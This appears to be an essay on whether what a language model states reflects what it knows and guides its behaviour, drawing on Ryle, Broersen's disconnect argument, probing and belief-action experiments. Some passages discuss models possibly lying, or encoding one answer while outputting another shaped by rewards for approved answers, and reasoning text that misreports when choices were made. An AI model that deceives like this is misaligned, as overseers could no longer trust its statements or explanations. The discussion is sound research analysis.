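# Whether what a language model says can be taken as what it knows

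## Statements, knowledge and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it acquires most of its abilities from a very large body of human writing. When asked for the rules of chess, it will give them, including the ones that casual players forget. It will state facts, rules of grammar and moral principles just as fluently. A model's other behaviour does not always fit such statements, although most people take them as reports of what the model knows.

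In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight in chess. ChatGPT correctly answered that it cannot, and added that only the knight can jump over other pieces. But in a game that one of Marcus's readers sent in, ChatGPT jumped a queen over a knight. The answer and the game came from separate conversations, so the model's input did not include the answer when it made the move.

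ChatGPT may have known the rule and slipped, as a tired player might. It may have been able to state the rule without knowing it. Or it may have known the rule but lost track of where the knight stood. Marcus holds that the model never forms a proper picture of either the board or the rules. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, treats illegal moves as one symptom of a general "disconnect", meaning that a chatbot's behaviour does not depend on the knowledge it states. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, found that illegal moves become more frequent in unfamiliar positions, even though the rules don't change. A correct answer and an illegal move are not enough to choose between these explanations, so it helps to start with how a model produces such answers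 and moves.

### Predicting the next token

In the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens as input and outputs a probability distribution, which gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next.

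According to *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), a user who prompts a language model is really asking which words are likely to follow the prompt, given the statistics of human text. A good continuation of "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is "Neil Armstrong", and a good continuation of "Twinkle twinkle" is "little star". The model performs the same task in both cases, although the first completion gives a fact about the world and the second completes a line from a nursery rhyme.

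A partly trained model might continue the fragment "The bishop moves" with the following probabilities (the numbers are invented). The last column shows the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

| Next token | Probability p | Loss (−log p) if the text continues this way |
|---|---|---|
| diagonally | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| along | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| any | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| sideways | 0.01 | 4.61 |
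| all other tokens together | 0.02 | depends on the token |

The training text already contains the true next token, so nobody has to label anything. If that token is "diagonally", the loss is −log 0.80, or 0.22 with natural logarithms. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. An algorithm then works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and nudges it slightly that way. After the nudge "diagonally" might have a probability of 0.84 and a loss of 0.17. For a whole text, the losses at each token add up:

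L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

where p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability that the model gives to the third token after reading the first two. Training repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

The formula does not refer to truth. If "sideways" followed the fragment in one text out of ten, and nothing earlier in the text hinted at which kind of text it was, the average loss would be lowest when the model gave "sideways" a probability of 0.1. A model can still acquire something like knowledge during training. A model that tracked the positions of the pieces would predict the records of chess games better than one that did not, so training favours such tracking wherever the parameters can achieve it. How often they do has to be determined by experiment.

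Training pushes a language model to predict both a page of chess rules and the record of a chess game well, but no term in the loss compares the two texts. The loss alone therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the same internal machinery to state the rules and to make moves.

The software writes text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats the process with the longer text. With the numbers above, four runs in five would give "diagonally" and one in a hundred would give "sideways". (Operators can also make the software favour the most likely tokens more strongly.) This randomness makes it harder to infer what a model knows from a single mistake. If a model puts 2% of its probability on illegal moves at every turn, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 moves is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A single output, whether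 an illegal move or a correct recitation, is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually plays or answers. Repeating the question many times or reading the probabilities directly gives better evidence.

### Post-training and reasoning text

A model trained only to predict tokens continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with another question instead of an answer, since its training data contain many quizzes and exam papers. Shanahan describes one remedy. Developers put the opening of a script, hidden from the user, before the question. In the script, a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent" answers a few questions correctly, which makes another correct answer the most likely continuation.

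The more thorough remedy is post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Broersen notes that a chatbot has to stop when its answer is complete and carry out tasks such as translating a passage or finding the fault in a program. Designers select and write examples of this behaviour and train the model further on them. The learning mechanism is usually much the same as before, but the data are carefully chosen. A second kind of post-training uses scores from people or other programs as rewards, making high-scoring answers more probable.

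Post-training can target what a model states or what it does. Rewarding accurate explanations of chess does not by itself reward legal moves, and a model that explains the rules badly can still pass an automatic check for legal moves. Good statements after post-training may therefore reflect little more than training on the statements themselves.

Many models now also write reasoning text, a passage that the model produces for itself before its answer or action. This text can affect what follows because, in the sampling loop, every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. If a model writes "the knight on d4 blocks the queen on d1" and then picks a move, that sentence is among the inputs to the move, whereas a statement from an earlier, separate conversation is not. The model can still write the sentence and then move the queen through the knight. Pleiss and colleagues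 found that reasoning text improved play but did not eliminate illegal moves.

### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished reciting rules from being able to apply them long before language models existed. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises and can recite them all, but still plays stupidly. More maxims about when to apply the earlier ones would not help, because he would have to apply those too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that the ability to apply truths cannot consist in having more truths. He wrote that "Knowing a rule is knowing how", and that this knowledge shows in performance.

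In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) returned to chess with the example of a boy learning the game. The boy knows how to play if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent breaks the rules, even if he learned by watching and cannot state a single rule. Being able only to recite the rules is not enough. "Normally" allows for occasional mistakes, and we should allow for them in a language model too. How often a model makes mistakes, and in which positions, matters more than a single mistake.

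Declarative knowledge is knowledge that something is true, which a person can state in a sentence. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, and a person shows it by doing the thing. Some of the evidence for separating them comes from the amnesic patient HM, whose case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. After brain surgery, HM could not form new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He still needed someone to explain the task again before each trial, so even in his case the two kinds of knowledge were not completely separate.

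Some philosophers, called intellectualists, reject Ryle's division between knowing how and knowing that. For them, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. But suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner now knows the relevant fact and may still be unable to swim. Intellectualists often reply that the beginner does not yet grasp the fact in the practical way that swimming requires. So even on their view, being able to repeat the instructor's sentence is not enough for knowing how to swim, and the two camps differ less than they seem to when it comes to judging a language model.

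Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, applied the distinction to language models. They defined declarative knowledge as the basic facts needed to answer a question and procedural knowledge as a general strategy for solving it, then gave models written hints of each kind and measured how much the hints reduced errors. This sorts the contents of a prompt sensibly, but a written strategy is still a set of sentences. On Ryle's account, the procedural knowledge would lie in carrying out the strategy, and that is the sense that matters when comparing a model's statements with its behaviour.

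### Justified true belief, and what a book contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the three conditions philosophers usually use to approach declarative knowledge. A person knows that something is so if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. The third condition rules out lucky guesses. Most philosophers now think the three together are not sufficient, because of examples such as one from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara. Travellers mistake a mirage for water, and when they reach the spot they happen to find real water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was reasonable, but it was true only by luck.

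The definition of knowledge as justified true belief is hard to apply to a language model. A model's statements are often false, as Broersen observes, and it is unclear what would justify them. Belief is the hardest of the three conditions to apply. Broersen takes believing to involve committing oneself to a claim despite uncertainty, and finds it difficult to attribute either the commitment or the hesitation to a model.

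Some philosophers accept a looser sense of "know" that requires only true belief. In this sense, a teacher can find out how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria by counting those who answer "Vienna". A model would pass that test as well as any pupil. But the teacher assumes that pupils have beliefs, and whether a model has any is disputed.

In a looser sense, knowledge needs no believer, as when a chess manual contains knowledge of chess. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but points out that "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech. Broersen also speaks of a model's knowledge in roughly the way people speak of the knowledge in a text, and explicitly assumes that what a chatbot states can stand as the declarative knowledge it possesses. This face-value reading treats what a model states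 as what it knows, without further evidence. The reading is harmless for a chess manual, which consists only of its statements, but a model also plays chess.

### What a model states, what it encodes and what it does

We can compare what a model states, for example that a queen cannot jump over a knight, with what it does, such as the chess moves it makes. In a chatbot both are text, as Broersen stresses, so they differ in what the text is used for. The statement about the queen describes a rule, whereas "Qd7", which moves the queen to d7, either obeys the rules or breaks them.

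The last item is what the model's internal states encode. Between input and output, a model computes activations, which are lists of numbers, usually thousands for each token at each of many layers. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read one piece of information from the activations.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model's internal states encode the presence of a knight on d4. The researcher runs the model on several thousand game records, saves the activations after the last move of each, and labels each case "knight on d4" or "no knight on d4". A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then tests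 the probe on games not used in training. If it does much better than always guessing the more common label, the activations carry information about the knight.

An accurate probe may not show that the model represents the knight's position, because a powerful classifier might compute the position from traces of the moves. This is a reason to keep probes simple and to compare their results with those from an untrained model. A probe that fails, however, may just be too simple to find information that the model contains.

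The larger problem is that a model can contain information it doesn't use. For example, a tiny model might have three activations, a, b and c, and score a queen move as 2a − b. If c is 1 when a knight blocks the queen's path and 0 when the path is clear, a probe that looks at c will detect the knight perfectly. But c is not in the formula, so the model gives the move the same score whether or not a knight is in the way. To find out whether a real model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the output changes.

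The question of whether a model's statements show what it knows therefore splits in two. The first question is whether a statement reflects something the model holds or is a string of words it reproduces when given a familiar prompt. Asking in unfamiliar wording and probing the model's internal states both help to answer this. The second is whether what the model holds guides its behaviour. This requires counterfactual dependence, meaning that the behaviour would have been different had the knowledge been different. Broersen takes this standard from the knowledge-based systems of classical AI, which choose their actions by consulting an explicit store of knowledge. If a programmer deletes the rule against jumping over pieces from a chess program of this kind, the program starts making such jumps with its queen. A language model has no such line of code to delete, so researchers alter its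 activations, prompt or training data and look for a change in what it does.

The two answers can differ. Ryle's boy who learned by watching is guided by rules he cannot state, and a model might be too. A model may also be using the knowledge it states even when its behaviour clashes with the statement. ChatGPT may have known the rule about queens and applied it to a board on which it had the knight on the wrong square. Researchers could distinguish that case from one in which the rule played no part in the move by probing for the knight's position and then changing the activations that encode it.

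## Broersen's argument that stated knowledge does not guide behaviour

In a September 2025 preprint, Broersen argues that the knowledge a chatbot states never guides its behaviour, and that training it on more text cannot change this. If he is right, when a model states the rules of chess correctly, we have no reason to expect it to make legal moves, except that people who state the rules correctly also tend to follow them.

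### The steps of the argument

Broersen counts everything a chatbot writes as behaviour and sorts it into eight levels. Spelling and grammar are at the bottom, followed by the correct use of concepts. Truth-telling is the fourth level and ethical conduct is the highest. The levels also include logic, rationality and social conduct. Higher levels build on lower ones, so their patterns are more abstract and harder to learn from text.

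Truth-telling has a special role, because it supplies the statements against which an observer can check the other levels. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a chatbot states as true can stand as its declarative knowledge.
2. An agent acts on its knowledge only if some mechanism makes its behaviour counterfactually dependent on that knowledge.
3. Token prediction teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which. It provides no mechanism by which the content of a sentence could govern the model's behaviour.
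4. So the knowledge a chatbot reports is never the basis of its behaviour, even when the two agree. (This is Broersen's first claim.)
5. More training supplies more patterns but no new mechanism, so it can hide the disconnect and cannot remove it. (This is his second claim.)
6. Talking about ethics takes only the easier patterns of the lower levels, whereas behaving ethically takes the hardest patterns of all. So the disconnect shows most at the top of the hierarchy. (This is his third claim.)

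The standard in the second step is the one that knowledge-based systems meet. In such a system, according to Broersen, knowledge and behaviour cannot come apart, because the behaviour follows from the knowledge. (That is true of the design. A real chess program can have a bug that makes it ignore one of its rules.)

Epistemologists have a similar standard for belief, called the basing relation. To know something, a person has to believe it because of the evidence for it. A student who gives the right answer but ignores the teacher's sound explanation does not meet this standard. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies it to language models, which sometimes act correctly but explain the action badly, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. The faulty explanations are better evidence that a model's explanations and actions are not linked.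 A failed fix may only mean that the problem was too hard to fix, just as a doctor can correctly diagnose an incurable disease.

The first step, taking what a chatbot says at face value, is partly a stipulation. Broersen borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between the world of conscious, knowing subjects and the world of knowledge recorded in books, proofs and theories. Broersen places a chatbot's knowledge in the second world, so this step does not depend on whether the chatbot believes anything.

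This makes "the knowledge a chatbot states" ambiguous. It can mean the sentence the chatbot wrote or the stored information that let it write the sentence. If it means the sentence, the first claim is almost trivially true across conversations, since a sentence written in one conversation is not an input to a chess move in another. If it means the stored information, the claim is far more interesting, because the same information might produce both the sentence and the move. But then the claim needs evidence about what happens inside the model, which stipulating a meaning for "knowledge" cannot provide.

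### Performative contradictions

Broersen draws everyday evidence from performative contradictions, speech acts whose performance contradicts their content, such as saying "I am asleep". In one small experiment, he got a chatbot to confirm that chatbots should comply with users' special requests, but when he then asked it to stop responding, it responded. He admits that this may seem unfair, since the software forces the chatbot to answer, but he thinks a chatbot that cannot stay silent should at least be able to say so.

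His other example is a chatbot that apologises for a mistake and then makes it again. This is better evidence, because nothing in the software forces the chatbot to repeat the mistake. He attributes the apology to post-training, which teaches a model to apologise whenever a user complains.

Such cases show that a chatbot can act contrary to what it says. They do not establish the first claim, that its words and conduct are never connected, because an unreliable connection would produce the same contradictions. A thermostat with a loose wire, for example, sometimes fails to turn on the heating in a cold room, but it does control the heating whenever the wire makes contact.

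Broersen also counts hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce fluently, as a symptom of the disconnect. In his view, a model keeps following the patterns of language however far the content has drifted from the truth. This is hard to reconcile with the face-value reading, on which a hallucinated fact is something false that the model "knows". A hallucination is a failure of truth-telling, and he holds that truth-telling is the one level at which there can be no disconnect, because the behaviour and the stated knowledge are the same thing.

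### A grammar book that breaks its own rules

Broersen supports the third step mainly with a thought experiment. He imagines a very large body of English texts about English grammar whose authors teach a wrong grammar but write in the ordinary one. He doesn't specify the wrong grammar, but it could, for example, reverse the verb endings, so that a verb has no ending after a singular subject and an -s after a plural one, as in "the dog bark" and "the dogs barks". A typical sentence in these texts would then be "A singular subject takes a verb with no ending", which breaks the rule it states because "subject" is singular and "takes" ends in -s.

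A model trained on these texts would learn to give "takes" a high probability after "A singular subject", because the texts use that verb form. It would also learn to give "no ending" a high probability a few words later, because the texts teach that rule. Both predictions reduce the loss, and nothing in training identifies the conflict between them. The finished model would therefore state the false rule in sentences that break it. A person reading the texts aloud would notice the conflict, and might object that she was only reading what was written.

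Broersen also imagines training models on chess texts that get the rules badly wrong but discuss games made up of legal moves, and on ethics texts that are offensive but recommend courteous discussion. He did not train any of these models, but it is easy to believe the training would work. If it would, he argues, statements and behaviour must be "entirely independent" in language models.

This does not follow. Suppose that a model stores the rule about verb endings somewhere in its parameters. It could use the stored rule in at least three ways:

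| How the model stores the rule | Fits ordinary English texts | Fits the self-contradicting texts | Changing one copy changes both what it states and how it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies for stating and for writing | yes | yes | no |
| One shared copy | yes | no | yes |
| One copy, reversed when the model states it | no | yes | yes |

A model trained on the self-contradicting texts could not have the shared copy, but it could have the reversed one. Its false statements would then depend entirely on the rule it writes by, just as a compass with the wrong end of its needle painted red always points the wrong way but still responds to the Earth's magnetic field. So even a model that always contradicted itself might have a connection between its statements and its behaviour.

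The more important case is a model trained on ordinary texts, in which people mostly follow the rules they state. Separate copies and a shared copy would then produce the same text, so the loss would be the same for both. The thought experiment shows that token prediction does not guarantee a connection between what a model states and what it does, but not that a model trained on coherent text lacks one.

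There is also some reason to expect a connection between stated knowledge and behaviour. Many ordinary texts state a rule and then apply it. A manual for a new board game, for example, might explain that pawns move sideways and then show a few sample turns. A model that has never seen the game can predict those turns well only by using the rule it has just read, so training on such manuals favours using stated rules. Training on the self-contradicting texts doesn't favour this, or even favours the opposite, because a model predicts those texts better if it ignores the rules it reads.

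Broersen considers whether attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one, could allow a stated rule to guide behaviour. He argues that attention deals only in low-level patterns and is nothing like interpreting a sentence. But the standard he set was counterfactual dependence. By that standard, behaviour depends on the stated rule if the model would have predicted different sample turns after reading a different rule, whether or not we call the process interpretation.

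Broersen also assumes that a model cannot detect conflicts between its training texts. That is doubtful too. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found that models took up new definitions more readily from a source whose earlier definitions had fitted the rest of the data.

### Why statements and behaviour usually agree

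Current chatbots explain English spelling correctly and spell correctly. Broersen attributes this agreement to a common cause, the people who wrote the training texts. People who can spell write accurate explanations of spelling and also spell correctly in their other writing, so a model that imitates both kinds of text will produce explanations that match its spelling. Similarly, a falling barometer is correlated with storms because a drop in air pressure causes both, and nobody can prevent a storm by tampering with the barometer. He argues that more training strengthens the correlation between a model's explanations and its spelling but does not make it causal.

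This is a good reason not to infer a connection between what a model says and what it does from their agreement alone, but a weaker reason to deny one, because it explains how the agreement arose and not how the trained model maintains it. A chess pupil may learn both to state the rules and to play legally from the same teacher. The teacher is the common cause of both, but the pupil may or may not think of the rules when she plays.

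Broersen accepts that the pattern in which a model stores a rule is physical and could in principle cause the right behaviour through some mechanism. He holds that language models lack this mechanism. That claim depends on the internals of particular models, and he offers no measurements of them.

### Instructions in the prompt

Developers often put hidden instructions before a conversation, for example to make a chatbot polite. Broersen concedes in a footnote that when a chatbot obeys these instructions, its behaviour does rest on the declarative knowledge they contain. He thinks this makes matters worse overall, because the instructions can conflict with what the model learned in training. He also finds it strange that a model follows ethical instructions only to the extent that it has learned to be obedient.

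The concession undermines the word "never" in the first claim. Once a chatbot has stated a rule, the statement is part of its input for the rest of the conversation, just as a hidden instruction is. Broersen imagines a chatbot that says which chess opening works best against a certain famous player. The user then claims to be that player and starts a game. Broersen sees no guarantee that the chatbot will choose that opening, since in his view it plays from the games in its training data and not from its own advice. But the advice is now in its input. Someone could test whether this makes a difference by playing the game many times with and without the advice.

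Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, ran a comparable experiment on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a small grid with walls, pick up a key and unlock a door. At each step it wrote reasoning text and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers cut the reasoning short, added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, and made it choose immediately. When the model at that point gave less than 70% probability to the move it would eventually have made, the added sentence always changed its choice. When the probability was 95% or more, the sentence still changed the choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6%.

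In another test, Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning it had written for a different decision. The model then assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that reasoning had led to, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in the current position.

Text in a model's input can therefore have a large effect on what it does, contrary to a strict reading of the first claim. But this is not quite the dependence we would want from a knowledge-based agent, which would have checked the borrowed reasoning against the grid. The model's reasoning text was also poor evidence of when it chose a move. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where that text explicitly stated a final choice, the model's forced choices had already settled, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

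The grid experiments also produced errors similar to the queen's jump over a knight. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues give as illustrations, the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked in a separate run, that the way was blocked. Three selected cases can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that information a model can report may not affect its choice when the report is not in its input.

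### Whether more training can help

Even a statement in the same reasoning text may not be enough to guide a model's behaviour. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model a set of buttons with random rewards. They told it to use a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger the less often the model has pressed that button. The model had to write out the scores, then press the highest-scoring button.

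Gemma 2 identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. This supports Broersen better than his own examples do, because the researchers counted the failures and the correct calculation was in the input when the model chose. Gemma 2 usually did not act on its own correct calculations, whereas a single inserted sentence easily changed what gpt-oss-20b did. One possible reason is that the inserted sentence named a move, while a model given a list of scores still has to work out which option to choose.

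Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of the model with rewards for good results. Both collected more reward afterwards, and the smallest also tried more buttons. The researchers conclude that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. The evidence is indirect, since a model can collect more reward without following its own calculations more closely. But the written reasoning did matter, because when the smallest model trained without it, it barely reached the level at which it had started the training with reasoning.

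These were all small or medium-sized models, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Still, the experiment shows why the second claim doesn't extend easily beyond token prediction. The model received more reward when its reasoning led to a good choice, so the training could directly reinforce a connection between reasoning and choice. Predicting existing text doesn't encourage that connection in quite the same way.

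Broersen expects training on human feedback to deepen the disconnect. Annotators reject outputs for moral reasons, but the model never receives those reasons as text, so its ethical conduct comes from the annotators while its ethical statements come from its original training data. He adds that such training usually affects only a model's final layers or works like a filter on its output. This differs from the standard method described by Schmied and colleagues, in which the algorithm adjusts the language model itself. His main worry still holds, because a model can be rewarded for good conduct even if its stated principles play no part in producing it.

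There is less evidence for the third claim, that the disconnect shows most in ethics. Broersen points out that unethical behaviour has been the biggest concern about chatbots. To test the claim, someone would have to measure how often a model's statements and behaviour disagree in grammar, chess and ethics, using the same method for each. Even if they disagreed more often in ethics, that would not show that the model's statements and behaviour are unconnected there, because the same result would occur if ethical conduct were harder.

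### Lying and misinterpretation

Broersen defends the face-value reading against two objections. The first is that models may be lying, behaving in line with what they take to be true but stating something else. He replies that a liar must believe one thing and publicly commit to the opposite, and that there is no reason to think models can do either. He adds that models could not have learned to lie from dishonest authors, because a lie and an honest mistake produce the same pattern of tokens.

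The point about belief has some merit, but the point about tokens does not. A false sentence may look the same whether or not it is a lie, but the surrounding text often differs. In a novel, the narrator may reveal that a character knows where the money is just before the character denies it, and a model has to keep track of this to predict the rest of the scene. The objection also does not depend on lying. A model's internal states might encode one answer while its output gives another, for example because post-training rewarded answers that people liked, and researchers can test for this without deciding whether the model believes anything. Sampling can also give different answers to the same question, so it is unclear which one to treat as what the model knows.

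The second objection draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how we could interpret a completely unfamiliar language. To work out what the speakers' sentences mean, we need to know what they believe, but we can learn what they believe only from their sentences. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which we generously credit the speakers with some beliefs, work out meanings that fit them, and then revise both together. By the same principle, when a chatbot's words and behaviour clash, we may have misunderstood its words.

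Broersen gives three replies:

- A chatbot's behaviour also consists of words, so a new interpretation would change the behaviour along with the statements, and there is no reason to expect the two to match afterwards.
- Charity assumes that the speaker is rational, and whether a chatbot acts rationally on its knowledge is the very thing in dispute.
- We read the training texts as ordinary English, so we should read the output in the same way.

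The reply about ordinary English is the most convincing. The reply about behaviour works for a conversation but not for the grid experiments, where a program turned the model's choice into a movement and so fixed what "left" meant. Charity need not beg the question either, since an interpreter can start by assuming rationality and drop the assumption if no consistent interpretation emerges. But Broersen is right to reject the objection, and chess provides a simpler reason. ChatGPT makes illegal moves only occasionally, and no alternative meaning of "queen" or "jump" would fit both those moves and its legal ones.

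### Human inconsistency

People also act against what they know, but Broersen argues that they respond differently from chatbots when someone points out the contradiction. They give reasons or excuses, think it over, and change either their behaviour or their view of themselves, whereas a chatbot apologises only because it has learned to. He adds that we know how this process works in people because we experience it ourselves. He also doubts that we can trust a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour, because nothing ties the explanation to whatever produced the behaviour.

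Psychologists have reached a similar conclusion about people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had mattered.

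In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide". Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by observing their own thinking. Such explanations are right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

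Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and a student whose mother used Tide may have been partly right about the reason. Their conclusion is still contested. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts it with the view of the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who in 1984 defended verbal reports as a rich source of data on thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the objection that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may not know that position influenced her but still correctly describe how she compared the stockings.

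Even on a cautious reading, these studies weaken the appeal to what we experience in ourselves. They do not show that people's knowledge fails to guide them, because the shoppers had never claimed to know anything about the effect of position. They also do not refute the observation that people restore consistency. Another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe supports that observation, though not in the form Broersen has in mind. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students to write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had written freely moved towards the position in their essay, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one. They had brought their opinions into line with their behaviour without noticing or reflecting on the change.

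So a chatbot need not reflect on a contradiction to resolve it. The comparison with people depends on whether its behaviour changes after someone points out the contradiction, and how long the change lasts. Within a conversation, the complaint becomes part of the input and can affect the next answer. In a new conversation it is gone unless the software saves it or developers train the model on it, whereas a person who has accepted a correction usually still follows it in the next game.

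## Whether token prediction can produce beliefs and assertions

Broersen describes a chatbot's knowledge as something that requires no believer, like the knowledge in a book. But many ordinary questions about chatbots do require one. A chatbot can lie only if it believes something other than what it says, and it can take back a claim only if it presented that claim as true. A belief is a state of taking something to be so, while an assertion is the act of presenting something as true and vouching for it. A witness who stays silent has beliefs but asserts nothing, and a pupil who reads a sentence from the board says it without asserting it.

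### What the training objective rules out

Shanahan distinguishes the bare model, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token, from the whole system that a user talks to. He thinks it is a category mistake to say that the bare model has beliefs. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, knowing that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

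In his view, post-training changes little. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half hates. Before post-training, a model might be equally likely to complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or an insult. After raters have rewarded neutral answers, it completes the sentence with "well-known politician". Neither output is the model's opinion of Frump. The user is still asking for a likely continuation, but now one raters would approve of.

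The whole system is at least the right kind of thing to have beliefs, but Shanahan holds that a simple chatbot has none because it cannot check its words against the world and revise them. He allows that systems that can do this might have beliefs. Many current assistants search the web, run programs and change their answer when a program fails, so they come closer to meeting this condition than the chatbots of 2022 did, at least within a conversation.

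Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, find a gap in Shanahan's argument that, because the bare model predicts text, its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict other texts, as tracking the pieces helps it predict chess records. The writers of travel guides, news reports and customs regulations have never read one another, but they agree on where Burundi is because it really is there. A model that stored the location once could use it to predict all of these texts.

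This shows only that belief is possible. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their shared mistakes, so it might do better by tracking what people say than what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann also cite work on environments in which evolution does not favour accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

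### Whether a model's words mean anything

A sentence has to mean something before anyone can assert it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that meaning requires a kind of intention that models lack.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, although her sentence would be true if "bat" had its other sense. So her intention determines what she said, even when another interpretation would be more sensible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else, and a speaker has to tie her words to the conventions of one language rather than another.

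On their account, Sita's intention doesn't require conscious planning. She has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in the first concept leading her to speak. They argue that a model has nothing comparable, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, in every sentence. The same kind of network can also process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words.

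The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step of processing. As Levinstein and Herrmann explain, each layer of the network updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. After a few layers, "bat" will have one vector in "In the cave we saw a bat" and another in "He bought a ball and a bat". If the first vector leads the model to write about wings, that comes close to the kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Sita. They also ask a harder question, which is what makes such a vector stand for bats at all. But nothing in a pattern of firing neurons marks it as standing for bats either, so they must also explain what makes Sita's concept stand for bats.

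People choose words for what they mean, so the statistics of their texts depend partly on meaning. This is a problem for one argument that language models are not sensitive to meaning. Under that argument, if people spoke a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings, and their texts had the same statistics as ours, a model would learn the same parameters from them. But if "bat" meant "teapot", people would use the word in different sentences, and the statistics would stay the same only if people wrote about teapots what we write about bats.

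Externalists about meaning hold that words get their content from the outside world. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats this to her teacher. The proof was Gödel's, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. She is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. A model also gets its names from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that to refer to the same person, someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks that intention.

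In 2021, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of a body of information in its training data, even if it has no intention to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name Muhammad, so a model that tells one of them his credit score might, on this theory, be referring to a famous boxer. The objection works if each name has a single source, but it is weaker if the source can vary with the context, as the model's vectors for a name do.

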